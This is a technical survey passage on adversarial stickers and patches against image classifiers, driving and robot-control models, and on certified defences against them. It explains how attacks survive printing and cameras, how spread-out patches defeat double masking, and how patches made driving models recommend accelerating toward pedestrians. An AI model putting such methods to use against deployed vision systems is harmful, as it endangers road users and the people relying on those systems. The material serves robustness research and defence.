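The strength of the change matters as well as its arrangement. In another test by Zhong and Liu, an ordinary ImageNet-100 network attacked with a circle of 208 pixels had 44.2% robust accuracy when each value could change by at most 8/255, and 8.8% when the limit was 64/255. Fu and colleagues found that strength could also change which network did better. When the attacker could alter all 256 pixels of one tile by at most 8/255, DeiT-S led ResNet-50, 66.8% to 51.2%. When the limit was 128/255, ResNet-50 led, 24.6% to 14.5%. Both tests had the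 same pixel budget, so nobody could have predicted from the pixel count alone which network would better withstand a faint patch and which a vivid one.

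## What changes when a digital patch becomes a printed sticker

Zhong and Liu, and Rao and colleagues, tested patches that existed only in image files, so each model received exactly the colours the attack had chosen. A sticker on a real sign must be printed and photographed, and software usually resizes and compresses the photograph before the model receives it. Most of these steps weaken an isolated pixel far more than a connected patch, but an L0 limit counts changed pixels the same way in both cases.

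### What printing does to colour and detail

A printer cannot reproduce every colour that an image file can store, and L0 attacks tend to use the colours that are hardest to print. Sparse-RS, for example, uses only extreme colours, but printed black still reflects some light, and ink cannot match the most vivid colours in a file.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, introduced a penalty for unprintable colours in 2016. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the published account of the stop-sign stickers, used the same penalty:

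NPS = Σ Π |p̂ − p|

The sum runs over the colours p̂ in the sticker, and the product runs over the colours p that the printer can produce. A colour that the printer can match exactly adds nothing to the penalty. If a printer can produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, then a grey of 0.5 adds zero, while pure white (1.0) adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045.

Fine detail also prints badly, so many designers add a second penalty, called total variation, for differences between neighbouring pixels. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) used it for patches on simulated roadside advertisements in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. For each pixel, their formula squares the differences from the next pixel down and the next pixel across, adds the squares and takes the square root. The penalty is the total over all pixels. One white pixel on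 a black background scores 3.4. Twenty-five white pixels far apart score 85, while a solid five-by-five square scores 19. Both arrangements use the same pixel budget, but the penalty steers the attack away from the scattered one.

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) tested how much of its effect an ordinary digital attack loses in printing. They altered six ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. The network classified five of the six correctly before the attack and none afterwards. When they printed the altered images on an office laser printer and photographed them with a phone, the network got three right. It still classified five of the unaltered photographs correctly after printing, so printing alone did not lower its accuracy. Six images are too few for a reliable rate, and because all the changes were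 faint, the test gives little evidence about how a single bright pixel would print.

### What the camera does to an isolated pixel

The best-known physical tests used posters, patches, eyeglasses or dots on a lens, not isolated pixels, so the effect on isolated pixels has to be calculated. The table gives the largest change that remains after each step, as a percentage of the original change. The calculation assumes that the patch is a single colour and that each pixel of the new image averages the area it covers.

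| Step | One isolated pixel | Patch of 20 by 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The light falls to half its strength | 50 | 50 |
| The camera views the sign from 60° to one side | 50 | 100 |
| The lens blurs the image, with a standard deviation of one pixel | 15 | 100 |
| The image shrinks to half its width and height | 25 | 100 |
| The image shrinks to an eighth of its width and height | 1.6 | 100 |

Dimmer light affects isolated pixels and patches equally because it scales every pixel value. The other steps in printing and photographing a sticker mix each pixel with its neighbours. This dilutes an isolated pixel, whose neighbours are all unchanged, but has little effect on a pixel in the middle of a patch, whose neighbours are the same colour. Greater distance has the same effect as shrinking the image, since a sign twice as far away is half as wide and half as high in the photograph. A patch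 with a fine pattern keeps its average colour but loses detail, and the finer the pattern, the more its pixels are diluted as isolated ones would be.

Blur can also raise the L0 distance while weakening the attack. When a lens blurs a single white pixel on a black background by the amount in the table, nearly 30 pixels change slightly, and the largest change falls to 15% of its original size. *Adversarial camera stickers* documents an extreme case of blur, with dots stuck to the lens. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot made the spot in the picture fainter but no smaller.

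JPEG compression also tends to preserve solid patches better than isolated pixels. It divides a photograph into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of 64 patterns from uniform to very fine, and stores the finest patterns least accurately. A single bright pixel requires both coarse and fine patterns, whereas a solid square that fills the block requires only the uniform one. Many JPEG files also store colour at half the resolution of brightness, so one pixel's colour spreads over a group of four.

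Together, these steps can remove almost everything an isolated pixel contributes. Fernandez and colleagues simulated a scene in which a pattern of 512 by 512 pixels fills a metre-wide advertising panel at a bus shelter. When the car is 10 metres from the crossing, the panel takes up 5–7% of the width of the camera's picture, or about 96 to 134 of its 1,920 pixels. One of the driving models they tested accepts images only 336 pixels wide. If software shrinks the whole picture to that width, the panel is 17 to 24 pixels across. Each of those pixels then blends a part of the pattern more than 20 pixels wide, so changing one pixel of the pattern would make almost no difference to the model's input.

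### One sticker, many pixel counts

A sticker has a size in centimetres, but it has no pixel count until a camera photographs it and software resizes the photograph. A sticker that fills 10% of the image covers about 102 pixels at a resolution of 32 by 32, about 5,018 at 224 by 224, and 1.2 million at 12 megapixels.

Zhong and Liu's budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 do not grow in proportion to image size. The table's last column converts each budget into a square sticker on a 76-centimetre stop sign, a sign size Eykholt and colleagues used, assuming the sign just fills the image.

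| Image size | All pixels | Sticker covering 10% | L0 budget | Share of the image | Width of a square sticker with that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 102 | 20 | 2.0% | 10.6 cm |
| 224 by 224 | 50,176 | 5,018 | 200 | 0.4% | 4.8 cm |

The ImageNet-100 budget of 200 pixels is ten times the 20-pixel budget for small images, but it allows a sticker less than half as wide relative to the image. A sticker covering 10% of the image needs about five times the smaller budget and about 25 times the larger one. The printed eyeglasses that Wu and colleagues simulated, at 6.5% of the image, would cover about 3,261 pixels at 224 by 224. Robust accuracy at 200 pixels on large images is therefore evidence about much smaller objects than robust accuracy at 20 pixels on small ones.

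The number of pixels a sticker covers also depends on how far away the camera is. Eykholt and colleagues photographed their signs from 5 to 40 feet away. At 40 feet the sign is an eighth as wide in the photograph as at 5 feet, so the same sticker covers about one sixty-fourth as many pixels. Their classifiers worked on a crop of the sign resized to a fixed size, which keeps the count roughly constant at the model's input, although a distant sign contains less detail. If a model receives the whole scene instead, the count falls with distance. The share of the sign that the sticker covers is a steadier measure, because distance and viewing angle shrink the sign and the sticker together.

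### Averaging over the views a camera might have

An attacker cannot know exactly how the camera will see a sticker. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues developed in 2017. It looks for a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views:

1. Place the current pattern in a training photograph.
2. Apply a random change, such as a rotation, a shift, or a difference in brightness or scale.
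3. Run the model and measure how close it comes to the label the attacker wants.
4. Repeat for many photographs and random changes, and average the results.
5. Adjust the pattern to improve the average, then start again.

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, write the problem as

min over δ of E_A [ Σⱼ L(xⱼ ⊕ Aδ, y) ]

Here δ is the patch, A is a random transformation, xⱼ is a training photograph, ⊕ means pasting the transformed patch into the photograph, and y is the label the attacker wants. E_A is the average over transformations, and L is low when the model gives label y.

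Optimising for average success across views favours patterns that work from many angles over those that work very well from only one. Suppose one pattern fools the model in 95% of photographs taken straight on and 10% of all others, while a second fools it in 60% of photographs from any angle. If one photograph in ten is taken straight on, the first pattern succeeds 18.5% of the time and the second 60%. Optimising a digital attack for a single straight-on image would favour the first pattern.

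Averaging over random shifts also tends to favour connected shapes. Fernandez and colleagues shifted their patched images at random by up to five pixels in each direction, which gives 121 positions. An isolated pixel that works in only one place would land there once in 121 tries on average, whereas a 20 by 20 patch would cover at least 56% of its intended area after any shift. The patch loses this advantage only if the model errs wherever the isolated pixel lands.

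Pintor and colleagues used the method to make ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each covering about 5% of a 224 by 224 image. They allowed rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels, and optimised each patch against three networks at once. They then digitally pasted the patches into 5,000 photographs and tested 127 networks. Among the networks they examined more closely, three adversarially trained ones lost about as much accuracy as three ordinary ones, though the patches almost never made the adversarially trained networks give the intended label. The random transformations make the patches better suited to printing, but the tests used only image files, so they do not show how well a printed patch would work.

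Simulated views can leave out effects that matter in reality, so Eykholt and colleagues mixed computer-generated changes with real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. Their attack jointly minimises the size of the change, the penalty for unprintable colours, and the average failure to produce the chosen label.

### The first printed glasses, patches and stickers

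Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made two face recognition networks, whose weights they knew, mistake the wearer for someone else. One network could recognise 10 people and the other 143, and both identified about 97% of unaltered test images correctly. Three of the researchers wore the frames. They succeeded at least 80% of the time when any wrong identity would do, and 87.87%, 88% and 16.13% of the time when the frames had to produce one particular identity. Frames of similar area therefore gave very different results, depending on the wearer and the target.

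The following year Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a small piece of printed paper placed beside an object. According to *Adversarial camera stickers*, the patch makes a classifier label any object next to it as a toaster. Since the patch does not have to touch the object, it can be made without information about the particular object or scene. The frames and the later stop-sign stickers, by contrast, were each made for a particular wearer or sign.

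For the stop-sign experiments, Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers, one on 17 kinds of US sign (91% accurate) and one on German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones (95.7% accurate). Besides stickers, they tested a full-size printed poster of a stop sign with faint changes all over it. The percentages show how often each classifier gave the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

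| Change | Classifier | Still photographs | Video from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint poster | US signs | 100 | 100 |
| Graffiti-like stickers | US signs | 66.67 | – |
| Abstract-art stickers | US signs | 100 | 84.8 |
| Abstract-art stickers | German signs | 80 | 87.5 |

Each figure for still photographs covers only 15 combinations of distance and angle. The graffiti-like stickers failed five times, always at 10 feet or less, and worked at every greater distance up to 40 feet. Distance did not weaken these large shapes as it would weaken isolated pixels. For the video, the researchers filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame.

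The researchers helped the stickers by cropping each photograph by hand to match the ones used in designing the attack. With random crops that kept most of the sign in view, the abstract-art stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one, though they still caused some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases. *Adversarial camera stickers* cites a 2017 test in which these stickers failed to fool the best object detectors of the time, which have to find a sign in a whole scene before naming it. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted the attack to an object detector.

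### Sparsity as a guide to where a sticker should go

Before the final design, Eykholt and colleagues used an attack with an L1 sparsity penalty to choose where the stickers would go. This attack could change the whole surface of the sign. After looking at the result, they placed sticker-shaped masks over the vulnerable areas.

This is the founding experiments' best support for a link between sparse attacks and stickers, but it is limited. The attack penalised the sum of the changes, with no limit on how many pixels could change, and people decided where the masks should go. Eykholt and colleagues report no comparison with stickers placed elsewhere, so the experiment does not show how much the sparse attack improved the placement. The result supports using sparse attacks to look for weak areas, but not using a model's L0 robustness to predict how a sticker will affect it.

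*Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) also confirms that position matters. Its attack uses ready-made everyday stickers and chooses only where to put them on a face and at what angle. In one test, the researchers tried a sticker in every permitted position on 2,000 photographs of faces, leaving the eyes and mouth uncovered. Among the faces that the sticker could disguise at all, more than 96% had their successful positions grouped in one or a few areas, so a sticker pasted slightly off target can still work.

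Choosing only position and angle also avoids printing errors, since the sticker already exists and its colours are fixed. In the best result on a real face, the wearer was misidentified in 98.46% of video frames while changing pose. The digital attacks reached at most 81.78%, but that rate was measured over photographs of many more faces, so it is not directly comparable with a best case on a real face. The sticker covered about the same number of pixels wherever the digital search placed it, so a pixel budget could not have separated the positions that worked from those that did not.

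### Physical attacks that change most of the picture

A physical attack doesn't have to be sparse. The faint poster changed the whole face of the sign and did at least as well as the stickers in every comparison on the same classifier. Dots on a camera lens affect everything the camera sees, not just the sign.

In one illustration from *Adversarial camera stickers*, a dot has a radius of 40 pixels and replaces 30% of the original colour at its centre, 11% at the radius and 0.5% at twice that distance. Near the middle of a 224 by 224 image, such a dot can change up to about 25,000 pixels, or half the picture, by at least one brightness level if it contrasts strongly with the scene. No value changes by more than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. A single dot on the lens can therefore change more than 100 times as many pixels as a 200-pixel L0 budget allows.

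The researchers printed single dots, photographed the same scene with and without them, and fitted a formula for blurred dots to the difference. They then optimised only the dots' positions and colours, with the colours chosen from a set of ten. When colour, size and opacity were unrestricted, the attack made a classifier label 83% of test images of street signs as projectors, but it relied on bright colours that no printer could put on a transparent sticker. With six printable dots, the average success rate over 50 other target labels was 33%. Because the targets differ, the gap does not measure exactly how much printing weakens the attack, but it does show how the best digital attack can overstate what is possible with a sticker an attacker could make.

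Printed stickers with six dots worked better than expected from the digital tests. In five videos of 1,000 frames each, a camera with a sticker on its lens filmed a real keyboard, street sign or mug. The classifier gave the attacker's label in about 53% of frames and the right label in about 27%. The test covered only these few objects, and the results include no matching videos without a sticker. Changes of viewpoint may explain some of the errors, though they are unlikely to produce the attacker's label this often. The 49.6% that the paper's abstract gives for physically realisable attacks comes from a digital test with ten dots.

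An attacker can change a scene with light instead of a sticker. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small device that shines infrared light, which cameras can record but people cannot see, onto the wearer's face. In a study of a large set of face images, the researchers searched for usable infrared patterns and found one more than 70% of the time, but this figure does not measure how often the attack works when a person wears the device. Wei and colleagues also mention attacks that project patterns onto faces with visible light.

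Shadows fit a pixel budget equally badly. A shadow that darkens half of a 224 by 224 image by 30% changes about 25,000 pixels, but none by more than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

Xu and colleagues tested the most extreme case, printed photographs in which every pixel may change but only slightly. At each step of the search, their attack prints the current image, photographs it, and runs the model on the photograph. It cannot compute gradients through a printer, so it adjusts the file as if printing had changed nothing. This is a fair approximation because brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens the same spot in the photograph.

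With changes of at most 4/255 and 12 such steps, the model got none of the six printed images right. It got three right when the same kind of attack was run without printing in the loop. Faint changes can therefore sometimes survive being photographed, despite the objection in *Ti-Patch*. But the conditions were favourable: the attacker used flat sheets of paper, printed markers to help the software align each photograph, and their own printer and camera. A moving car would give the attacker far less control. Xu and colleagues also made faint patches that hid objects from a detector, but only in a driving simulator.

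### Commercial traffic-sign systems and robots

Commercial products add further processing between a model's output and what the car does. In a 2025 paper for the NDSS security conference, Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but this success did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than they had expected from academic tests. They say one likely reason is that many systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it.

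If a system remembers what it detected in earlier frames, hiding a sign from it is harder than the single-frame success rate suggests. The abstract-art stickers produced the attacker's chosen label in 84.8% of frames from a moving car. If errors on different frames were independent, the stickers would succeed on 20 frames in a row only about 4% of the time. The true chance is higher because neighbouring frames look alike, but a system that needs to recognise a sign only once still has many chances to do so.

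Fernandez and colleagues measured both kinds of success on three vision-language driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their patches made the models recommend a dangerous action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5–76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8–6.3% in the baseline. The errors lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, and each approach was 8 to 12 frames long. Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that such weaknesses carry over to real vehicles, but they did not print the patches.

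The newest tests involve robots. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movements. One set of results is labelled "Physical" because they designed the patches using a model trained on recordings of real robots, but these results also come from a simulator. When the attackers could see only the robot's actions, the robot failed 79.3% of its tasks. But it also failed 23.5% without a patch and 39.5% with an ordinary, unoptimised one, so part of the effect comes from any unfamiliar object being in view.

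Han and colleagues also printed a patch and tested it on a real robot arm that was moving a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, continued when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that a printed patch can stop the arm in that setting, but they report only one task and no success rate.

In *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues tested how much a patch's position matters. They optimised a patch 25 centimetres wide against one robot-control model, then tried it in simulation on that model and four others. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, as a range across the five models.

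| Patch | Position | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.00–99.00 |
| Random colours | At the object to be moved | 62.25–92.25 |
| Optimised | Lower right of the table | 77.00–91.25 |
| Optimised | Lower left of the table | 72.75–86.25 |
| Optimised | Centre of the table | 50.00–80.25 |
| Optimised | At the object to be moved | 24.25–49.25 |

With the same colours and physical size, the optimised patch did far more harm near the object than elsewhere, although the object could hide part of the patch from the camera. On the model used to design the patch, random colours near the object did more harm than the optimised pattern did anywhere else on the table. Liu and colleagues report that printed versions also disrupted a real robot, but the main text gives no success rates.

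## Choosing a threat model for a sticker or patch attack

The same printed patch can do great harm in one place and little in another, so a test of robustness to stickers must specify how large the stickers may be, how many there are, where they may go and how the camera will view them, as well as how many pixels may change. Researchers have used six main threat models. The table gives the computation each one requires as the number of times the tester must run the model on each image, unless noted otherwise.

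| Threat model | What the attacker may do | What it leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Give any k pixels any colour | Stickers larger than k pixels, printing, viewing conditions | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| One rectangle | Put any pattern in one rectangle of a set size, anywhere | Separate stickers, other shapes, printing, viewing conditions | A few dozen to about 40,000 |
| Several patches | Put any pattern in two or more patches | Printing, viewing conditions | Possible placements multiply with each patch |
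| Fixed mask | Put any pattern in one set shape and place, such as spectacle frames | Every other shape and place | A few hundred, with no search for a position |
| Rendered views | Use a pattern that works across simulated angles, distances and lighting | Whatever the simulator leaves out | Every step repeated for many views |
| Printed stickers | Attach real stickers to a real object | Conditions that nobody photographed | Printing, mounting and photographing each design |

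### Training against rectangles

In 2019, Wu and colleagues made the best-known argument for replacing the usual distances with a sticker-like threat model. They tested two standard defences against simulated stickers: randomised smoothing and adversarial training against L-infinity attacks. Randomised smoothing, which works best against L2 attacks, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label.

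The first experiment used a fixed mask, a pair of spectacle frames covering 6.5% of the image, and let the attacker choose the colours. The network recognised ten people and was 98.9% accurate before the attack. The best network trained against L-infinity attacks was less than 70% accurate on unaltered faces and less than 40% accurate against strong versions of the spectacle attack. A network defended with smoothing instead was less than 20% accurate, even against fairly weak versions.

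The other test used 40 images of stop signs, with stickers in the same places as in the original stop-sign experiments. The table gives accuracy in per cent after attacks of different lengths.

| Defence | No stickers | 10 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 42.5 | 25.0 |
| L-infinity training | 97.5 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Randomised smoothing | 100 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Rectangle training, full search | 100 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
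| Rectangle training, faster search | 100 | 85.0 | 84.0 |

Each sign is worth 2.5 points, so the best rectangle-trained network's lead over smoothing after 1,000 steps is about 11 signs. That network gained robustness but lost some accuracy on the full set of traffic signs, where it scored 92.5%, compared with 98.7% for the undefended network.

Rectangle training is ordinary adversarial training with a different attack:

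1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image and record the model's loss at each position.
2. Keep the position with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the colours inside the rectangle there with PGD, changing each value by up to half its range.

Using a grey rectangle to find the position saves much computation, because the colour search in step 3 runs once per image instead of once per position. This shortcut can miss a position where plain grey does little harm but a well-chosen pattern would do a lot. Wu and colleagues also tried only every second pixel on signs and every fifth on faces. The faster search adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle, then tries the grey rectangle only at the positions with the highest totals, 10 for a sign or 30 for a face.

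The training rectangles covered about 5% of a sign image and 10% of a face image. The protection carried over to two shapes not used in training, the spectacle frames and the stop-sign stickers, which were several separate small rectangles.

Rectangle training protected less well against larger patches. Wu and colleagues designed one square patch to work on many faces and pasted it at random positions. When the patch covered 15% of the image, a rectangle-trained network kept 96.5% accuracy, compared with 33.8% for smoothing, 28.9% for L-infinity training and 19.4% for no defence. When it covered 25%, the rectangle-trained network kept 44.1%. Patches designed and placed for each image would have been harder to resist.

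### Whether the wrong threat model was to blame

Wu and colleagues attributed the standard defences' poor results to the difference between stickers and attacks limited by L-infinity or L2 distance. They had also considered that L-infinity and L2 attacks might be too hard to train against, so they tested the defended face networks on the kinds of change each defence was meant to resist. The defences worked against these attacks. An L-infinity-trained network kept 73.6% accuracy when every value could change by up to 8/255, and a smoothed network kept 83.0% at an L2 distance of 3.

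The networks had clearly learned from their training, but the stickers differed from the training attacks in size as well as shape. If every value inside the spectacle frames changed by half its range, the L2 distance would be about 50, more than 16 times the distance in the smoothing test. The other explanation also has some support, because ordinary L-infinity training made no progress at a limit of 16/255, and sign networks trained at 32/255 misclassified more than 90% of unaltered test images. An L-infinity limit low enough for training to succeed was therefore far too low to cover a sticker.

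The study tested no networks trained against L0 attacks, so the failure of L-infinity and L2 defences is not direct evidence of how an L0 defence would perform. It also added the frames, stickers and patches only digitally, so its accuracies may understate robustness to printed ones.

### Later evidence on L-infinity training

L-infinity training helps somewhat against small patches. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. L-infinity training raised accuracy under this attack from 1.2% to 14.5% for a ResNet-50, from 4.1% to 18.7% for XCiT-S (a vision transformer with some convolutional layers), and from 0.0% to 21.4% for DeiT-S (a standard vision transformer).

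Their search was much more thorough than testing with a grey rectangle. It adjusted the colours for 20 steps at each of 365 positions, then for 480 more steps at the most promising fifth of them, or about 42,000 steps per photograph. Fu and colleagues had measured 24.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 against a patch of about this size and concluded that it resisted patches better than DeiT-S, but the difference almost disappeared under the stronger attack.

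Croce and Hein also ran several attacks on the same seven L-infinity-trained networks, which is a small test of the ranking claim. The L0 attack could change 100 pixels, and the frame attack could change a two-pixel border around the image. All figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

| Network | L-infinity | L2 | L0 | Patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 35.6 | 40.1 | 24.5 | 21.4 | 25.8 |
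| XCiT-S | 41.7 | 45.3 | 20.8 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2 | 30.6 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50, modified | 44.0 | 34.3 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 36.7 | 19.2 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 36.7 | 15.6 | 5.7 | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.2 | 20.2 | 5.1 | 16.4 | 19.7 |

The networks rank similarly in the L0 and patch columns, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is some of the better evidence for the ranking claim, but the L2 and patch rankings correlate nearly as well, at 0.75, so counting pixels explains little of the agreement. The correlation for L-infinity is lower, at 0.41.

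The patch and frame columns have a rank correlation of zero. ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network, came first against patches and last against frames, even though both attacks replace a connected group of pixels. These correlations are all imprecise, because there are only seven networks and some scores are within sampling error of one another. Still, a tester who cares about one shape should test that shape instead of relying on a ranking from another.

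### Certificates for a single patch

A patch attacker has far fewer options than a scattered-pixel attacker, which makes proofs easier. The L0 certificate described earlier classifies an image many times from randomly kept pixels, and weakens as the chance of keeping a changed pixel rises. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* lowers that chance by keeping a connected block or band of pixels. If the image is w pixels wide and h high, a patch of m by m pixels overlaps a block of s by s pixels in at most this share of positions:

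(m + s − 1)² / (w · h)

If the classifier keeps a 5 by 5 block of pixels from a CIFAR-10 photograph, the block overlaps a 5 by 5 patch at most 7.9% of the time. If it keeps 25 scattered pixels, at least one falls in the patch 46.5% of the time. For a certificate, the correct label therefore needs 57.9% of the votes with blocks and 96.5% with scattered pixels.

Bands did better than blocks in practice. A vertical band s pixels wide overlaps the patch in at most (m + s − 1)/w of the band's positions. For a band four pixels wide, this is 25%, and the network can use 128 pixels of the image. If those 128 pixels were scattered instead, about 97% of selections would overlap the patch and no certificate would be possible.

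### Double masking

PatchCleanser obtains much better certificates by covering the patch instead of hiding most of the image. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, assume that the defender knows the patch's maximum size but not its position. Their defence, double masking, works as follows:

1. Choose a set of masks such that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.
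2. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each masked image whose label differs from the majority, and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this check, return the majority label.

The defence always returns the right label if the network classifies the unattacked image correctly under every pair of masks. If someone adds a patch, at least one mask covers it and restores the right label, so the labels in step 2 cannot all be the same wrong one. In step 3, any wrong minority label fails because one of the second masks covers the patch. Step 4 cannot return a wrong majority label, because the right label would then be in the minority and would already have passed step 3.

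For a 32 by 32 pixel patch on a 224 by 224 image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough. Certifying an image then requires checking 666 combinations of one or two masks. A vision transformer with this defence classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, and Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% against any patch covering 2% of the image. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a 64 by 64 pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112 by 112 one. The defence took about 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy against 2% patches to 44.3%.

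Certified patches are much larger than certified pixel budgets:

| Dataset | Change covered by the proof | Method | Images certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Any 25 pixels | Random pixels kept | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | One 5 by 5 patch | Bands kept | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | One patch of the same relative size | Double masking | 89.1 |
| ImageNet | Any 16 pixels | Random pixels kept | About 50 |
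| ImageNet | One square of about 1,500 pixels | Double masking | 50.0 |

Both ImageNet rows use a version of ResNet-50, so most of the difference comes from the threat model and the method of proof. Levine and Feizi's certificate for 16 pixels holds wherever those pixels are, but the certificate for a 1,500-pixel square guarantees nothing about 16 scattered pixels that no single mask can cover.

A patch certificate also depends on which shapes are permitted. On a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against every rectangle of that area, from a thin strip to a square. The guarantee doesn't hold if the actual patch is larger than assumed or has a shape that wasn't included. Overestimating the size is safer and lowers certified accuracy only gradually.

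### Newer masking defences

Newer work still usually builds on double masking. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to images with several correct labels and describes it as the leading certificate for images with only one.

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure with a single round of masking, 75.5% instead of 62.1% on ImageNet for a 2% patch. Their masks cover each possible patch position exactly six times. When the labels disagree, the method returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. But the patch remains at least partly visible under all the other masks and can affect their labels. If one of those labels were correct, the right label would appear seven times and the method could return a wrong majority label. The paper's theorems concern how the masks cover the image, not this vote, so the 75.5% should not count as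 a guarantee without a separate proof.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) adapted double masking to models that control robots. These models output movements as continuous numbers, so two masked images rarely produce exactly the same output. CertVLA accepts the movement the model produces under one mask if adding any second mask changes it by no more than a set tolerance, calibrated on runs without an attack. A run counts as certified only if every decision in it passes. The certificate guarantees that each movement is close to one the model would have produced with the patch covered, but not that the robot completes its task.

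In simulated patch attacks, one defended model completed 94% of its tasks, all with certificates. Another completed 83.5%, but only 61.75% with certificates. On a real robot, a printed patch reduced successes from nine in ten trials to four. With the defence, the robot succeeded six times, and three of those successes were certified. The improvement from four to six could easily be chance, so the simulations are much better evidence. The guarantee holds only if the attack fits inside one square of known size in each camera view.

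### When stickers are spread out

The stop-sign stickers were not one connected patch, and an attacker can use several patches. Double masking can allow for this, but with the same 36 masks, certifying an image against two patches means checking 66,711 combinations of up to four masks instead of 666. Certified accuracy also falls. On Xiang and colleagues' 500-photograph sample, it was 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the image, but only 45.8% against two squares covering 1% each. A pixel count would treat these two threats as equal because the total area is the same.

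*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that assumes one patch against attacks that use many. The defence was double masking on an ImageNet network, set for one patch with the same total area as the attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranges where the paper tested two attacks of the same kind.

| Attack | 3% of image, no defence | 3%, defended | 12%, no defence | 12%, defended |
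|---|---|---|---|---|
| One connected patch | 4.7–6.2 | 89.1–89.5 | 0.0 | 78.9–81.6 |
| Ordinary separate stickers | 0.0 | 56.4 | 0.0 | 22.2 |
| Spread-out patches designed to survive masking | 4.4 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The proof never covered spread-out patches, so these results do not contradict it, but they show how much its assumption matters. The defence still helped against ordinary stickers, which lost some of their effect when a mask covered one of them, but attackers who planned for partial covering defeated it almost completely.

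He and colleagues add that the defence can certify wrong answers. With patches covering 3% of the image, 49.8% of the attacked photographs received the same wrong label under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues had already restricted certification to images whose correct label is known, because agreement under masks proves nothing without that label. A deployed system should therefore not present such agreement as proof that its answer is right.

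The defence had the same weakness against printed patches. He and colleagues printed two photographs of street signs, attached patches covering 12% of the image, and filmed them from up to 30° to each side at distances of 0.4 and 0.7 metres. Accuracy with the defence was at most 2.4%. This is good evidence that the patches still work when printed, though two flat photographs on a wall are an easier target than a sign on a road.

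The same assumption can fail without an attacker. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) points out that flaws in medical images may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places at once, so limits on the size and position of one patch often do not describe them.

### Photographs of stickered signs

A printed test can be small. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, bought six road signs and designed black and white stickers to make a classifier mistake each one for each of 15 other signs. They photographed all 90 combinations from the front. The classifier had labelled all the unaltered signs correctly. It mislabelled every stickered sign, giving the intended label in 95.6% of cases.

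Zhao and Stamm's results on defences show why photographs matter. Even when they gave a defence the stickers' positions from the digital design, filling in those areas from the surrounding image restored the right label on only 67.8% of the signs. They attribute most of the failures to slight differences between the planned and actual positions of the stickers, an error that a digital test would never contain. Two existing defences against single patches restored 22.2% and 0.0%. Zhao and Stamm's own best method restored 41.0% without any information about the attack.

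### A specification for a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a team must test a classifier that receives cropped images of traffic signs, 32 pixels wide and high, and wants to know how it would cope with stickers on a stop sign 76 centimetres wide. A suitable specification might be:

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Any wrong label, with speed limits reported separately |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full access to the model |
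| Total sticker area | 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the sign's face |
| Number of stickers | One, two and four, sharing the total area |
| Shape and position | Rectangles of any proportions, anywhere on the face but not beyond its edge |
| Colours | Any printable colour, and separately black and white only |
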